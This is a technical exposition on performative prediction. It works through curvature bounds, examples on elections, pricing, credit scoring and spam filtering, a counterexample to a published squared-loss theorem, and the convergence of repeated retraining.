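Across all one-unit changes in θ, σ_M is the smallest distance that the centre of the data moves, and σ_S² is the smallest mean squared distance that data points move relative to the centre.

Both bounds come from the three-term formula for the curvature. Suppose θ moves at unit speed in a fixed direction. Each data point then moves at a constant velocity, which may differ from point to point. Let s be the root-mean-square speed of the data points.

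- The loss term is at least γ, as before.
- The data term is at least γ_z s², because the loss at a point moving at a given speed has curvature of at least γ_z times the speed squared.
- The cross term is at least −βs, because the average speed is at most s.

The cross term counts twice, so the total curvature is at least γ − 2βs + γ_z s². Completing the square turns this into

γ − β²/γ_z + γ_z(s − β/γ_z)².

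The last term is never negative, so the curvature is at least γ − β²/γ_z however strong the shift is. The worst case is the speed s = β/γ_z, because the cross term is smaller at lower speeds and the data term grows faster than the cross term at higher speeds.

The bound that contains ε depends on the actual size of the shift. It subtracts a cross term based on the sensitivity ε, which reflects the direction in which the data respond most, and adds a data term based only on the direction in which they respond least. If some change in θ leaves the data unchanged, σ_M and σ_S are both zero, and the bound reduces to γ − 2εβ.

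When β² ≤ γγ_z, the bound γ − β²/γ_z is nonnegative, so every linear shift gives a convex risk. For smooth losses with curvature γ at every data point, the same inequality makes the loss jointly convex in the data and the model, which is already enough for a convex risk under linear shifts.

The simplest example from Miller and colleagues has outcomes with a normal distribution of mean εθ and variance 1, and the loss ½(z − θ)². The model predicts the number θ, and the outcomes centre on ε times the prediction. The performative risk is

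PR(θ) = ½ + ½(1 − ε)²θ².

Here γ = β = γ_z = 1 and σ_M = ε. The bound with ε gives 1 − 2ε + ε², which equals the true curvature (1 − ε)².

| ε | Guarantee from the general threshold theorem, 1 − 2ε | True curvature, (1 − ε)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | −5 | 4 |

At ε = 1, the outcomes centre on whatever the model predicts. The prediction error is then only noise, so the risk is ½ for every θ and every model is optimal. For any other ε, the optimum is unique.

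This example is closely related to the one that proved the threshold tight, where the data were at εθ and the loss was −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With γ = β = 1, adding ½z² to that loss gives ½(z − θ)². The added term does not depend on the model being evaluated, so retraining produces the same sequence of models with or without it. But it adds ½ε²θ² to the performative risk, which changes the curvature from 1 − 2ε to (1 − ε)².

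Perdomo's thesis suggests adding such terms on purpose. A school might want a model that predicts test scores well and also moves them towards a target z*. It could add (α/2)‖z − z*‖² to its loss, which raises γ_z by α and leaves γ and β unchanged. If the shift is linear and γ is positive, a large enough α makes the risk convex. Like a penalty on θ, this term changes the function being minimised, but here the school may want that change.

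This gain does not apply to the biased coin, even though squared error is strongly convex in the outcome. A larger θ changes how often the outcome is 1 but not the values it can take, so the coin is not a location-scale family. Therefore, if a bank's model affects only how often people default, the curvature of squared error in the outcome does not help make the bank's performative risk convex.

With several parameters, a linear shift can make the optimum easier to compute than a stable point. Suppose the data are at z = Aθ + b for some matrix A, and the loss is ½‖z − θ‖². The performative risk is half the squared length of (A − I)θ + b, where I is the identity matrix, so it is convex for every A. If A and b are known, finding the optimum is a convex quadratic problem. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that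 finding even an approximately stable point in this setting is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, a problem they consider unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. In their proof, each parameter lies between 0 and 1, and the problem is already hard when the sensitivity is slightly above γ/β, the threshold for retraining to converge.

Limits on the parameters can create extra stable points at the edges of the allowed region. Without limits, solving (I − A)θ = b would give a model that is both stable and optimal, if a solution exists. For example, let θ lie between 0 and 1 and let z = 3θ − 1. The unique optimum is θ = 1/2, which predicts the data exactly. But θ = 0 is also stable, because it sends the data to −1, and 0 is the closest prediction the model can make. Likewise, θ = 1 is stable because it sends the data to 2, and 1 is the closest prediction the model can make.

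### Outcomes that respond to the model

In many problems the model changes only some of the variables, called the performative variables. Strong convexity in the data, like smoothness and sensitivity, then has to hold only for those variables. For example, the squared-error loss ½(y − x·θ)² has curvature 1 in the outcome y, but it is not strongly convex in y and the features x jointly. If only the outcome responds to the model, γ_z = 1.

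Miller and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts of the final margin in an election. The features x, such as past polling averages, are static. A forecast of a large margin can persuade people not to vote, so the margin depends on the model:

y = g(x) + a·θ + ξ.

Here g is any function of the features, a is a fixed vector and ξ is noise with mean zero. The sensitivity is the length of a. The forecast is x·θ, so the residual, meaning the outcome minus the forecast, is

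g(x) + ξ + (a − x)·θ.

For given features and noise, the residual y − x·θ is a constant plus a linear function of θ. Its square is therefore convex in θ, and so is the average of the square, which is the performative risk. This holds for every g and a, however strongly voters respond. The same argument applies to the absolute error |y − x·θ|, although that loss is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

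This direct argument is stronger than the general bounds. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then γ = 1, β = √2 and γ_z = 1, so γ − β²/γ_z = −1, which does not guarantee convexity. A change in θ at right angles to a does not move the margin, so σ_M = 0 and the other bound is 1 − 2√2‖a‖, which guarantees convexity only when ‖a‖ is below about 0.35. The true curvature is at least 1 for every a. The bounds are weaker because they use only the lengths of x and a, and so allow for the worst possible alignment between them.

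For squared error, the curvature of the risk in a direction v is the average of ((x − a)·v)². The optimum is therefore unique unless, for some direction v, (x − a)·v is zero in practically every election. Moving θ in such a direction changes each forecast and the corresponding margin by the same amount, so the errors stay the same. This cannot happen if the covariance matrix of the features is invertible. If the model has an intercept, one feature always equals 1, so the covariance matrix is not invertible. The optimum is still unique if the other features have an invertible covariance matrix and the intercept's entry in a is not 1. If that entry is 1, raising the intercept by one point raises every forecast and every margin by one point, so the risk does not change.

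For features with mean zero and covariance matrix C, and with g(x) = b·x, Miller and colleagues give the optimum in closed form:

θ = (C + aaᵀ)⁻¹Cb.

With one feature of variance 1, b = 1 and a = 2, the optimum is θ = 0.2 and the stable point is θ = 1. The shift 2θ is the same in every election, but the model has no intercept to capture it, so the whole shift counts as error. Excluding the noise, which no model can predict, the risk is 2 at the stable point and 0.4 at the optimum. The optimal model has lower risk because it underestimates the effect of polling, which makes the shift in the vote smaller.

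The shift can also depend on the features. In an example from Perdomo's thesis, a trader predicts the price of a financial instrument, and the prediction pulls the price a fraction κ of the way towards itself. If y₀ is the price that would have occurred otherwise, the actual price is

y = y₀ + κ(x·θ − y₀).

With the loss (y − x·θ)², the residual is (1 − κ)(y₀ − x·θ). The performative risk is therefore (1 − κ)² times the ordinary squared-error risk on undisturbed prices, so it is convex for every κ. Unless κ = 1, it also has the same minimisers as the ordinary risk, so the trader could ignore the feedback and still find an optimum. At κ = 1, prices match the predictions and every model has zero risk.

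### A spread that responds to the model

A model can also affect how variable the outcomes are. In another example from Miller and colleagues, z has a normal distribution with a fixed mean μ and standard deviation ε|θ|, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². Then

PR(θ) = ½(μ − θ)² + ½ε²θ².

The stable point is θ = μ, because the mean is always the best prediction of the data. The performative optimum is μ/(1 + ε²). With μ = 10 and ε = 1, a forecast of 10 is right on average but produces a standard deviation of 10 and a risk of 50. A forecast of 5 is too low by 5 but halves the standard deviation, and the risk falls to 25. The gap in risk between the stable point and the optimum is ½μ²ε⁴/(1 + ε²), which grows without bound as μ increases.

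The true curvature of the risk is 1 + ε², but with ε as the sensitivity, the theorem guarantees only 1 − 2ε + ε² = (1 − ε)². At ε = 1, the true value is 2 and the guarantee is 0. The difference of 2ε is the allowance for the cross term, which is zero here. The slope of the loss in the model is θ − z, so its average depends on the data only through their mean, which does not move. As the distribution widens, points above the mean move up and points below it move down, and their effects on the average slope cancel. The bound does not account for this cancellation because sensitivity measures how far the data move, not in which direction.

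Part of the difference is also avoidable. When a normal distribution widens, most points move by less than the increase in the standard deviation, and the exact sensitivity is about 0.8ε. Using this value raises the guarantee at ε = 1 from 0 to about 0.4.

A self-fulfilling prophecy can have a convex risk too. Miller and colleagues take a positive static feature x, a parameter θ ≥ 0, and an outcome y equal to θx times an exponential random variable with mean 1. The loss is ½(y − θx)². For each x, the outcome has mean θx, so every model predicts the mean of the data it creates. Every model is therefore stable, and retraining never changes it.

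The variance of an exponential variable equals the square of its mean, so the expected loss for a given x is ½θ²x². Averaging over x gives

PR(θ) = ½θ²E[x²].

(The paper has θ²E[x²], without the loss's factor of ½.) The risk is strongly convex, and its unique optimum is θ = 0.

The bounds need care here because both the shift and the smoothness depend on the static feature x. For a given x, the slope of the loss changes by x per unit of y, and a unit change in θ moves the outcome an average distance of x. Miller and colleagues use the average of x for β, which makes γ − β²/γ_z equal to the variance of x. But outcomes move furthest where the slope is most responsive to them, so the correct calculation averages β² itself. That average is E[x²], which lowers the bound to zero but still proves convexity. The bound that contains ε, with its terms averaged over x, gives E[x²] − 2E[x²] + 2E[x²]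 = E[x²], which is the true curvature.

The optimum in this example, θ = 0, may be undesirable. There the model predicts an outcome of zero for everyone and is always right. Miller and colleagues compare self-fulfilling predictions to telling students that they will probably do badly in an exam, which may discourage them from studying. Adding a steering term to the loss can move the optimum. With x = 1, the term ½(y − 3)², which penalizes outcomes far from 3, moves the optimum from θ = 0 to θ = 1 and raises the curvature of the risk from 1 to 3. Every model is still stable, because the added term does not depend on the prediction.

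### Features that respond to the model

When the model shifts the features, a linear shift and a convex loss do not guarantee a convex risk. Suppose that every outcome is y = 1, and that people set their only feature to x = θ, the coefficient that the model places on it. The model predicts θx, and the loss is ½(y − θx)². The shift is linear, and the loss is convex in θ when x is fixed and convex in x when θ is fixed. But the prediction is θ², because the parameter multiplies a feature that has moved with it, and so

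PR(θ) = ½(1 − θ²)².

This has two optima, at θ = 1 and θ = −1, with a local maximum between them at θ = 0. In the election example, by contrast, the shift was added to the outcome, and the residual stayed linear in θ.

Mixture dominance holds here, but strong convexity fails. If the bank deploys θ = 0, everyone's feature is 0, so every model predicts 0 and has the same expected loss of ½, which means γ = 0. The loss is not strongly convex in the data either. The model θ = 0 predicts 0 whatever the feature is, so its loss does not change with x, and γ_z = 0.

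The performative risk can still have two optima after strong convexity in θ is restored. Suppose people's features differ, with x equal to θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. Then γ = 1, and the performative risk becomes ½(1 − θ²)² + ½θ². Its optima are now at about 0.71 and −0.71, where the risk is 0.375, compared with 0.5 at θ = 0. Because γ_z is still zero, convexity is guaranteed only for a small enough shift, and a sensitivity of 1 is too large.

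A penalty can make the risk convex but move the optimum to a worse model. Adding θ² to the original loss ½(y − θx)² gives a performative risk of ½ + ½θ⁴, which is convex. Its only minimiser is θ = 0, where the risk without the penalty is higher than anywhere else between the two original optima.

### The credit-scoring simulator

In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better decision from a model. Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulator of this kind from 18,357 people in the *Give Me Some Credit* data, about 45% of whom defaulted. A bank uses logistic regression to predict default from ten features, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Applicants can change three of them: how much of their available credit they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. The other seven, which include age, are fixed, and changing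 a feature does not change whether the person defaults.

A higher value of θ·x means a higher predicted risk, so applicants want to lower it. An applicant who starts with features x chooses new features x′ to maximise

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The first part is the benefit of a lower score, and the second is the cost of changing the features. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain the quadratic cost with income: a person might earn a little more by taking a second job, but a large increase is very hard to achieve. For the features that applicants can change, setting the derivative with respect to x′ to zero gives −θ − (x′ − x)/ε = 0, and so

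x′ = x − εθ.

For instance, if ε = 0.5 and the coefficient on open credit lines is 0.8, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.4 standard deviations. The benefit is 0.32 and the cost is 0.16. Lowering it by 0.8 would double the benefit to 0.64 but raise the cost to 0.64, leaving no gain.

Because the benefit is linear and the cost is quadratic, all applicants move by the same vector, wherever they start. The map is therefore a location family with sensitivity ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe a benefit of 1 for receiving a loan and 0 otherwise. With that benefit and the same quadratic cost, applicants would change their features only if they were rejected and could reach the cutoff by moving no further than √(2ε), so the shift would no longer be linear in θ.

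The bank's loss for one applicant is

log(1 + exp(θ·x)) − yθ·x + (γ/2)‖θ‖²,

where y = 1 means default. The last term is a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex in θ. For a fixed θ, the loss is convex in x, so mixture dominance holds, and the general threshold theorem applies.

The stronger result for location-scale families gives no improvement here, because the logistic loss is not strongly convex in the features. If p is the predicted probability of default, the curvature of the loss when x moves in a direction u is p(1 − p)(θ·u)². This is zero whenever u is at right angles to θ, since such a move does not change the score. With three features that can move, there are always such directions. At θ = 0 the curvature is zero in every direction, and it also approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The penalty does not involve x, so it adds no curvature in x. So γ_z = 0, and the only lower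 bound left on the curvature of the performative risk is γ − 2εβ.

That guarantee covers only very small shifts. Perdomo and colleagues set the penalty at γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and use a β of at least 2, so the threshold γ/(2β) is at most about 0.014. Within that threshold, even a coefficient of 1 would lead applicants to change a feature by no more than about 0.014 standard deviations.

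A steering term on the three strategic features could provide the missing curvature, but it would have to be very large. To make γ − β²/γ_z non-negative, γ_z would have to be at least 2²/0.054, or about 73. An applicant with one feature one standard deviation from its target would then add about 37 to the loss, while predicting a 50% chance of default adds only 0.69. The bank would be choosing a model mostly for how it changes applicants' features rather than for how well it predicts default.

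Miller and colleagues write the shift in their version of the simulator as x + εBθ, where B selects the features that applicants can change. The sign of the ε term is opposite to the one derived above, so features move in the direction that raises the predicted risk. The guarantee γ − 2εβ is the same in both versions, because it depends only on the size of the shift.

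## The direction of the shift in pricing and classification

The general threshold theorem has to allow for the worst possible cross term, −εβ, because ε measures only how far the data move, not the direction. But in some problems, people's reactions move the data in a direction that makes the cross term positive. A stronger shift then adds curvature, and the risk can be convex at any sensitivity.

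### Prices and demand

The simplest case is a seller choosing a price, a test problem from Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. The seller sets a price θ, and customers buy a quantity z with mean μ − pθ. Here μ is the demand at a price of zero, and p is the amount by which demand falls when the price rises by one unit. The seller wants as much revenue as possible, so the loss is −zθ. The decoupled risk is

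DPR(θ, φ) = −(μ − pθ)φ = −μφ + pθφ.

The loss and data terms are zero, as in the earlier saddle-shaped example with the loss zφ, so all the curvature comes from the cross term, which here is p. The performative risk −μθ + pθ² has curvature 2p, so it is strongly convex for every positive p, and the best price is μ/(2p). With μ = 10 and p = 2, the best price is 2.5, at which the seller sells 5 units and earns 12.5.

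The general theorem does not establish convexity here. The loss has γ = 0 and β = 1, and the sensitivity is p, so the theorem guarantees only that the curvature is at least −2p, whereas the true curvature is 2p. The stronger bounds for location-scale families do not help either, because the loss is linear in z and so γ_z = 0.

If demand rises with the price, perhaps because buyers take a high price as a sign of quality, then p is negative and the risk is concave, however weak the effect. Cyffers, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, use this contrast to argue that a limit on sensitivity is the wrong condition to look for, because convexity here depends on the direction of the shift rather than its size.

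With several goods, the mean demand is μ − Πθ for some matrix Π, and the risk is −μ·θ + θᵀΠθ. Its curvature along a unit vector v is 2vᵀΠv, so the risk is convex exactly when Π is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀΠv is never negative. Izzo and colleagues and Cyffers and colleagues both assume that each price affects only the demand for its own good. Π is then diagonal, and the risk is convex exactly when none of the diagonal entries is negative.

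If goods are substitutes, the signs on the diagonal are not enough to make the risk convex. Suppose that raising the price of tea by 1 lowers tea sales by 1 and raises coffee sales by c, and that raising the price of coffee by 1 lowers coffee sales by 1 and raises tea sales by c. Raising both prices by 1 then changes the sales of each good by c − 1. The risk is convex for c between 0 and 1. For c = 1.5, customers buy more of both goods when both prices go up, so revenue has no maximum without a cap on prices.

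Because the loss is linear in z, the performative risk depends on demand only through its mean. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same linear mean demand but draws the quantities from Poisson distributions, so that sales are whole numbers. The mean is the same, so the performative risk is unchanged. Poisson demand does require prices low enough to keep the mean non-negative, and μ/(2p) always meets this condition.

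Even when the performative risk is convex, a seller who ignores how demand responds to price can set prices too high. A fixed set of sales records holds demand constant, so as long as that demand is positive, a higher price always appears to bring in more revenue. In an experiment by Izzo and colleagues with five goods and prices capped at 5, retraining kept the price of every good at the cap.

### Classification when one class reacts

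Cyffers and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in classification. They use a push-forward model, in which a function that depends on θ is applied to a draw u from a fixed distribution. In their classification result, the function adds a vector linear in θ for only one of the two classes.

The classifier gives features x the score θ·x and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. A fixed share ρ of the population belongs to class 1, and these people do not react, so their features U₁ keep the same distribution under every model. Members of class 0 start with features U₀ and move to U₀ + Πθ. The loss is Φ(m), where the margin m is the score for a member of class 1 and minus the score for a member of class 0. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The performative risk is then

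PR(θ) = ρE[Φ(U₁·θ)] + (1 − ρ)E[Φ(−(U₀ + Πθ)·θ)].

A spam filter fits this description. In Izzo and colleagues' simulation, spammers rewrite their emails to get past the filter, while ordinary senders don't change theirs. Let spam be class 0. If each spammer weighs a higher score against a quadratic penalty for changing the email, as applicants do in the credit-scoring simulator, every spammer moves by εθ, and Π is ε times the identity matrix.

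The reaction raises the score of a class 0 member by θᵀΠθ. If Π is positive semidefinite, this is never negative, so class 0 moves towards the side of class 1 and the two become harder to tell apart. Cyffers and colleagues state that the performative risk is then convex, at any strength of shift, if either

- Φ is convex and non-increasing, like the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ; or
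- Φ is the squared loss (m − 1)².

The theorem doesn't require strong convexity or a bound on ε. It also doesn't follow from the result of Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues for losses that are jointly convex in data and model, because a loss that depends on the product θ·x is generally not jointly convex.

For a non-increasing loss, the proof takes a few lines. The margin of a class 1 member is linear in θ, so the loss Φ(u₁·θ) is convex. For a class 0 member with starting features u₀, write the score as

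s(θ) = u₀·θ + θᵀΠθ.

This is a quadratic, and it is convex because Π is positive semidefinite. The loss is g(s) = Φ(−s), which is convex and never falls as s rises. Let m = wθ + (1 − w)θ′ be a weighted average of two models. Convexity of s gives s(m) ≤ w s(θ) + (1 − w)s(θ′). Since g never falls, applying it to both sides keeps the inequality, and since g is convex,

g(s(m)) ≤ g(w s(θ) + (1 − w)s(θ′)) ≤ w g(s(θ)) + (1 − w)g(s(θ′)).

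So the loss is convex in θ for each person, and so is the average over people. The same argument works if class 1 also reacts, as long as its members move by −Π₁θ for a positive semidefinite Π₁. Their scores then fall, which again makes the classes harder to separate.

The three-term formula for the curvature shows where the direction enters. With a single feature and Π = p, the terms for one member of class 0 add up to

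g″(s)(u₀ + 2pθ)² + 2p g′(s).

The loss term, the data term and part of the cross term combine into the square, which cannot be negative. The rest of the cross term is 2p g′(s), which has the same sign as p because g′ is never negative.

When p is negative, members of class 0 lower their own scores, which makes them easier to recognise, and convexity can fail. Suppose that they all start at u₀ = 1 and move by −0.1θ, and that the loss is logistic. At θ = 5, the squared term in the curvature of their loss is zero, and the curvature is about −0.185. If class 1 stays at 2, its loss adds less than 0.001. A weaker shift only moves the negative curvature to larger θ. With a shift of −0.01θ, the curvature is about −0.02 at θ = 50. A bank or a mail provider that limits θ to a small range might never reach values where convexity fails.

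With the logistic or exponential loss and a positive definite Π, the term 2p g′(s) is strictly positive, and its counterpart with several features is positive in every direction, so there is only one optimum. With the hinge loss there can be many optima, because the loss is flat for margins above 1. For example, if class 1 is at 3 and class 0 is at −3, with Π = 0.5, every θ between about 0.36 and 5.64 makes all margins at least 1, so the risk is zero.

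### The squared loss

The squared loss (m − 1)² is not a non-increasing function of the margin. It rises again once the margin exceeds 1, so it penalises predictions for being too confidently correct. The composition argument therefore does not cover it, and Cyffers and colleagues give a different proof. Let μ₀ and Σ₀ be the mean and covariance matrix of class 0 before it reacts. The expected loss of class 0 is

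θᵀΣ₀θ + q(θ)², where q(θ) = 1 + μ₀·θ + θᵀΠθ.

The variance term is convex. The proof treats q² as convex because q is a convex polynomial, but squaring a convex function is guaranteed to preserve convexity only where the function is non-negative. For example, θ² − 1 is convex, but its square has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. In one dimension, the curvature of q² is 2(q′)² + 2qq″, which can be negative where q is negative and q′ is close to zero.

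This breaks the theorem for the squared loss. Take one feature, Π = 1 and two classes of equal size. Before reacting, class 0 has mean 3 and class 1 has mean 0, and both have standard deviation 0.1. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = ½ + 0.01θ² + ½(θ² + 3θ + 1)².

At θ = −1.5 the polynomial in brackets equals −1.25 and its slope is zero, so the curvature of the risk is 0.02 − 2.5 = −2.48. On either side there is a local minimum:

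| θ | Mean feature of class 0 after reacting | Mean score of class 0 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.61 | 0.39 | −1.02 | 0.568 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 | 1.304 |
| −0.38 | 2.62 | −1.00 | 0.501 |

The squared loss for class 0 is smallest at a score of −1. The classifier can reach that score with a small coefficient on a feature that has barely moved, or with a large coefficient on a feature that has moved most of the way to class 1. At coefficients between these two, the scores of class 0 are far below −1. The predictions are correct, but the loss increases with the distance below −1, so a shift that raises the scores lowers the loss. A gradient search that starts at θ = −2 ends at −2.61 and does not find the better model.

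The theorem holds again if q is never negative. When Π is symmetric and positive definite, q is smallest at θ = −½Π⁻¹μ₀, where it equals 1 − ¼μ₀ᵀΠ⁻¹μ₀. So the performative risk is convex if

μ₀ᵀΠ⁻¹μ₀ ≤ 4.

In the counterexample, the left side is 9. Raising Π from 1 to 2.25 lowers it to 4, so a stronger shift restores convexity here. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the variances also add curvature. If both standard deviations were 1.2 instead of 0.1, the risk would be convex with Π still equal to 1.

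Cyffers and colleagues illustrate the theorem by plotting the squared-loss risk for two bell curves, with class 0 centred at the origin. Since μ₀ = 0, the condition holds for every positive definite Π, and the plotted risk is convex.

An intercept causes more trouble for the squared loss. It acts as a feature that equals 1 for everyone and that nobody can change, so Π is only positive semidefinite and has no inverse. Lowering the intercept's coefficient can make q arbitrarily negative without changing how q curves along the other coefficients. The squared-loss risk is therefore never convex everywhere if that coefficient is unrestricted and class 0 can raise its score by changing at least one feature. The result for non-increasing losses still holds with an intercept, because its proof works for any positive semidefinite Π.

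No later version seems to correct the theorem. The NeurIPS 2024 proceedings version has the same squaring step, and *Optimizing Performative Learning* (Cyffers, 2026), a seminar talk from May, still refers to the 2024 paper.

### When both classes move the same way

In the credit-scoring simulator, defaulters and repayers move their features by the same vector, towards a lower predicted risk. This shift makes defaulters harder to recognise and repayers easier, so the theorem of Cyffers and colleagues does not apply.

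Take an applicant with a single feature x, who moves to x − εθ. The score is then s = θx − εθ², and the predicted probability of default is h = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Without the penalty, the logistic loss is log(1 + eˢ) − ys, where y = 1 means default. Differentiating twice with respect to θ gives

h(1 − h)(x − 2εθ)² + 2ε(y − h).

At x = 0 and θ = 0, the squared term is zero and h = 1/2. The curvature is then ε for a defaulter and −ε for a repayer.

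Much of this cancels across all applicants. The average of 2ε(y − h) is 2ε times the actual default rate minus the average predicted rate. If the bank's predictions are right on average for the applicants it gets, the shift does not reduce the curvature. Curvature falls only when the bank overstates the risk of default on average, which it can check from the records of its current model.

The same calculation gives a better guarantee for the simulator than the general theorem. The simulator's default rate is about 45% under every model, and the average prediction cannot exceed 1, so the shift removes at most 2ε × 0.55 = 1.1ε of curvature in any direction. The penalty adds about 0.054. The performative risk is therefore convex for ε up to about 0.05, whereas the general threshold was at most about 0.014. In Miller and colleagues' version of the simulator, features move the opposite way, and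 curvature falls when the bank understates the risk. The shift then removes at most 0.9ε, so the limit rises to about 0.06. At these limits, an applicant facing a coefficient of 1 would change a feature by only 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations.

If only the defaulters could change their features, the risk would be convex for every ε. Convexity in lending therefore depends on who reacts as well as on how strongly they react. Feedback can make the risk non-convex for a bank whose honest applicants also improve their credit files, but not for a mail provider whose ordinary users ignore the filter.

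### The link to robust classification

A classifier is adversarially robust if it performs well when an opponent can alter each data point within some limit. To train one, an engineer minimises the worst loss that any permitted alteration could cause. Cyffers and colleagues show that when the shift makes classification harder, minimising the performative risk becomes a problem of this kind.

Suppose that Φ is convex and non-increasing and that Π is symmetric and positive definite. Define the length ‖v‖_Π = √(vᵀΠv), and define ‖v‖_Π⁻¹ in the same way with the inverse matrix. Then

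PR(θ) = ρE[Φ(U₁·θ)] + (1 − ρ)E[max Φ(−(U₀ + Δ)·θ)],

where the maximum is over all alterations Δ with ‖Δ‖_Π⁻¹ ≤ ‖θ‖_Π. The opponent wants to make the score as high as possible, and so to maximise Δ·θ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Δ·θ is at most ‖Δ‖_Π⁻¹‖θ‖_Π, which the limit keeps to at most ‖θ‖²_Π. The alteration Δ = Πθ reaches this value, and it is exactly how class 0 moves. Spammers who merely weigh their own costs and benefits thus do as much damage as an opponent with that limit could.

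When Π = pI, the limit is ‖Δ‖ ≤ p‖θ‖. This limit grows with the size of the classifier's coefficients, whereas in ordinary robust training the engineer fixes it in advance. Relying more heavily on the features therefore lets class 0 move further. If only some features can change, the opponent can alter only those.

The formula also resembles regularisation, the practice of penalising large coefficients. The loss of a class 0 member is Φ(−U₀·θ − ‖θ‖²_Π), so the reaction subtracts a squared length from the margin. A ridge penalty has a similar effect, but it adds the same multiple of ‖θ‖² to everyone's loss. With the logistic loss, the subtraction has little effect on the loss of people whom the classifier already places far on the correct side.

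From this, Cyffers and colleagues derive a limit on the size of the optimum θ*. Let μ₁ be the mean of class 1 and write d = ρμ₁ − (1 − ρ)μ₀. The average margin under θ* is d·θ* − (1 − ρ)‖θ*‖²_Π. By Jensen's inequality, the risk of θ* is at least Φ of this average. It is also at most Φ(0), the risk of the model θ = 0. For the usual non-increasing losses, the average margin therefore cannot be negative, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

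‖θ*‖_Π ≤ ‖Π^(−1/2)d‖ / (1 − ρ).

For Π = pI this becomes ‖θ*‖ ≤ ‖d‖/(p(1 − ρ)), so the optimum shrinks to zero as the reaction gets stronger. Suppose there is one feature and two classes of equal size, with every member of class 1 at 1 and every member of class 0 starting at −1. With the logistic loss, the limit and the actual optimum are as follows.

| Strength of the shift p | Limit on the optimum | Actual optimum |
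|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.19 |

Without a shift, this problem has no optimum, because a larger coefficient always separates the two points more confidently. With any positive p, very large coefficients increase the risk, and the problem has exactly one optimum.

For regression, Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, find that the best ridge penalty also depends on the direction of the effect. Their outcomes have mean x·θ₀ + x·Dθ, where θ₀ is the true relationship without feedback and D is a diagonal matrix. They judge a retrained model by its error on the population before it reacted, rather than by the performative risk. With one feature of variance 1 and D = 0.3, the model reinforces the existing trend, and retraining without a penalty overshoots to θ₀/0.7. A penalty of weight 0.3 brings it back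 to θ₀. With D = −0.3, retraining without a penalty settles at θ₀/1.3, and the best weight is −0.3, which rewards larger coefficients.

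## Repeated retraining and convergence to a stable point

An organisation whose data keep shifting will usually retrain. It collects data under its current model, fits a new model to them, deploys it and starts again. Each refit minimises the decoupled risk DPR(θ, φ) over φ while the deployed model θ stays fixed, so retraining never compares models by their performative risk. Retraining can therefore be guaranteed to reach a unique stable point without the performative risk having a unique optimum, and vice versa.

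### The contraction theorem

Let G(θ) be the model that a bank gets by refitting on the data that θ produced. A stable point is a model with G(θ) = θ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss has strong convexity γ and smoothness β, and the distribution map has sensitivity ε, then

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

When ε is below γ/β, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 1/2, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value. If it is 0.99, the same reduction can take about 690 rounds.

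For the proof, let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′). On the data from θ, the best model is a, so the expected loss does not fall as one sets out from a towards b. Strong convexity then makes it slope upwards by the time one reaches b:

∇₂DPR(θ, b)·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².

On the data from θ′, the best model is b, so setting out from b towards a cannot lower the loss either:

∇₂DPR(θ′, b)·(b − a) ≤ 0.

The two left-hand sides differ only in their data, so smoothness and sensitivity bound their difference by εβ‖b − a‖‖θ − θ′‖, as in the convexity proof. Therefore γ‖b − a‖² ≤ εβ‖b − a‖‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ‖b − a‖ gives the theorem.

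Mixture dominance plays no part here. With a single parameter, the reason is easy to see. Differentiating the condition that G(θ) minimises the expected loss gives

G′(θ) = −(cross term)/(loss term), evaluated at φ = G(θ).

Repeated retraining is a contraction if the cross term is smaller in magnitude than the loss term, regardless of the cross term's sign. The sign does affect the convexity of the performative risk, which depends on the sum of the loss term, the data term and twice the cross term.

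The biased coin shows how much the two properties can differ. Let μ = 0 and let θ range from −0.25 to 0.25. Each refit multiplies θ by ε and clips the result to this range. The limit γ/β is 1.

| ε | Retraining from θ = 0.1 | Performative risk | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.2, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25, … | 1/4 + 5θ² | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.025, 0.006, 0.002, … | 1/4 + θ²/2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.075, 0.056, 0.042, … | 1/4 − θ²/2 | ±0.25 |
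| 2 | 0.2, 0.25, 0.25, … | 1/4 − 3θ² | ±0.25 |

At ε = −2 the risk is strongly convex, but retraining eventually alternates between the two worst models. At ε = 0.75 retraining converges to the worst model. At ε = 2 the sensitivity is twice the limit and the risk is concave, yet retraining reaches an optimum.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. In each example, the outcome y is a fixed function of the deployed θ.

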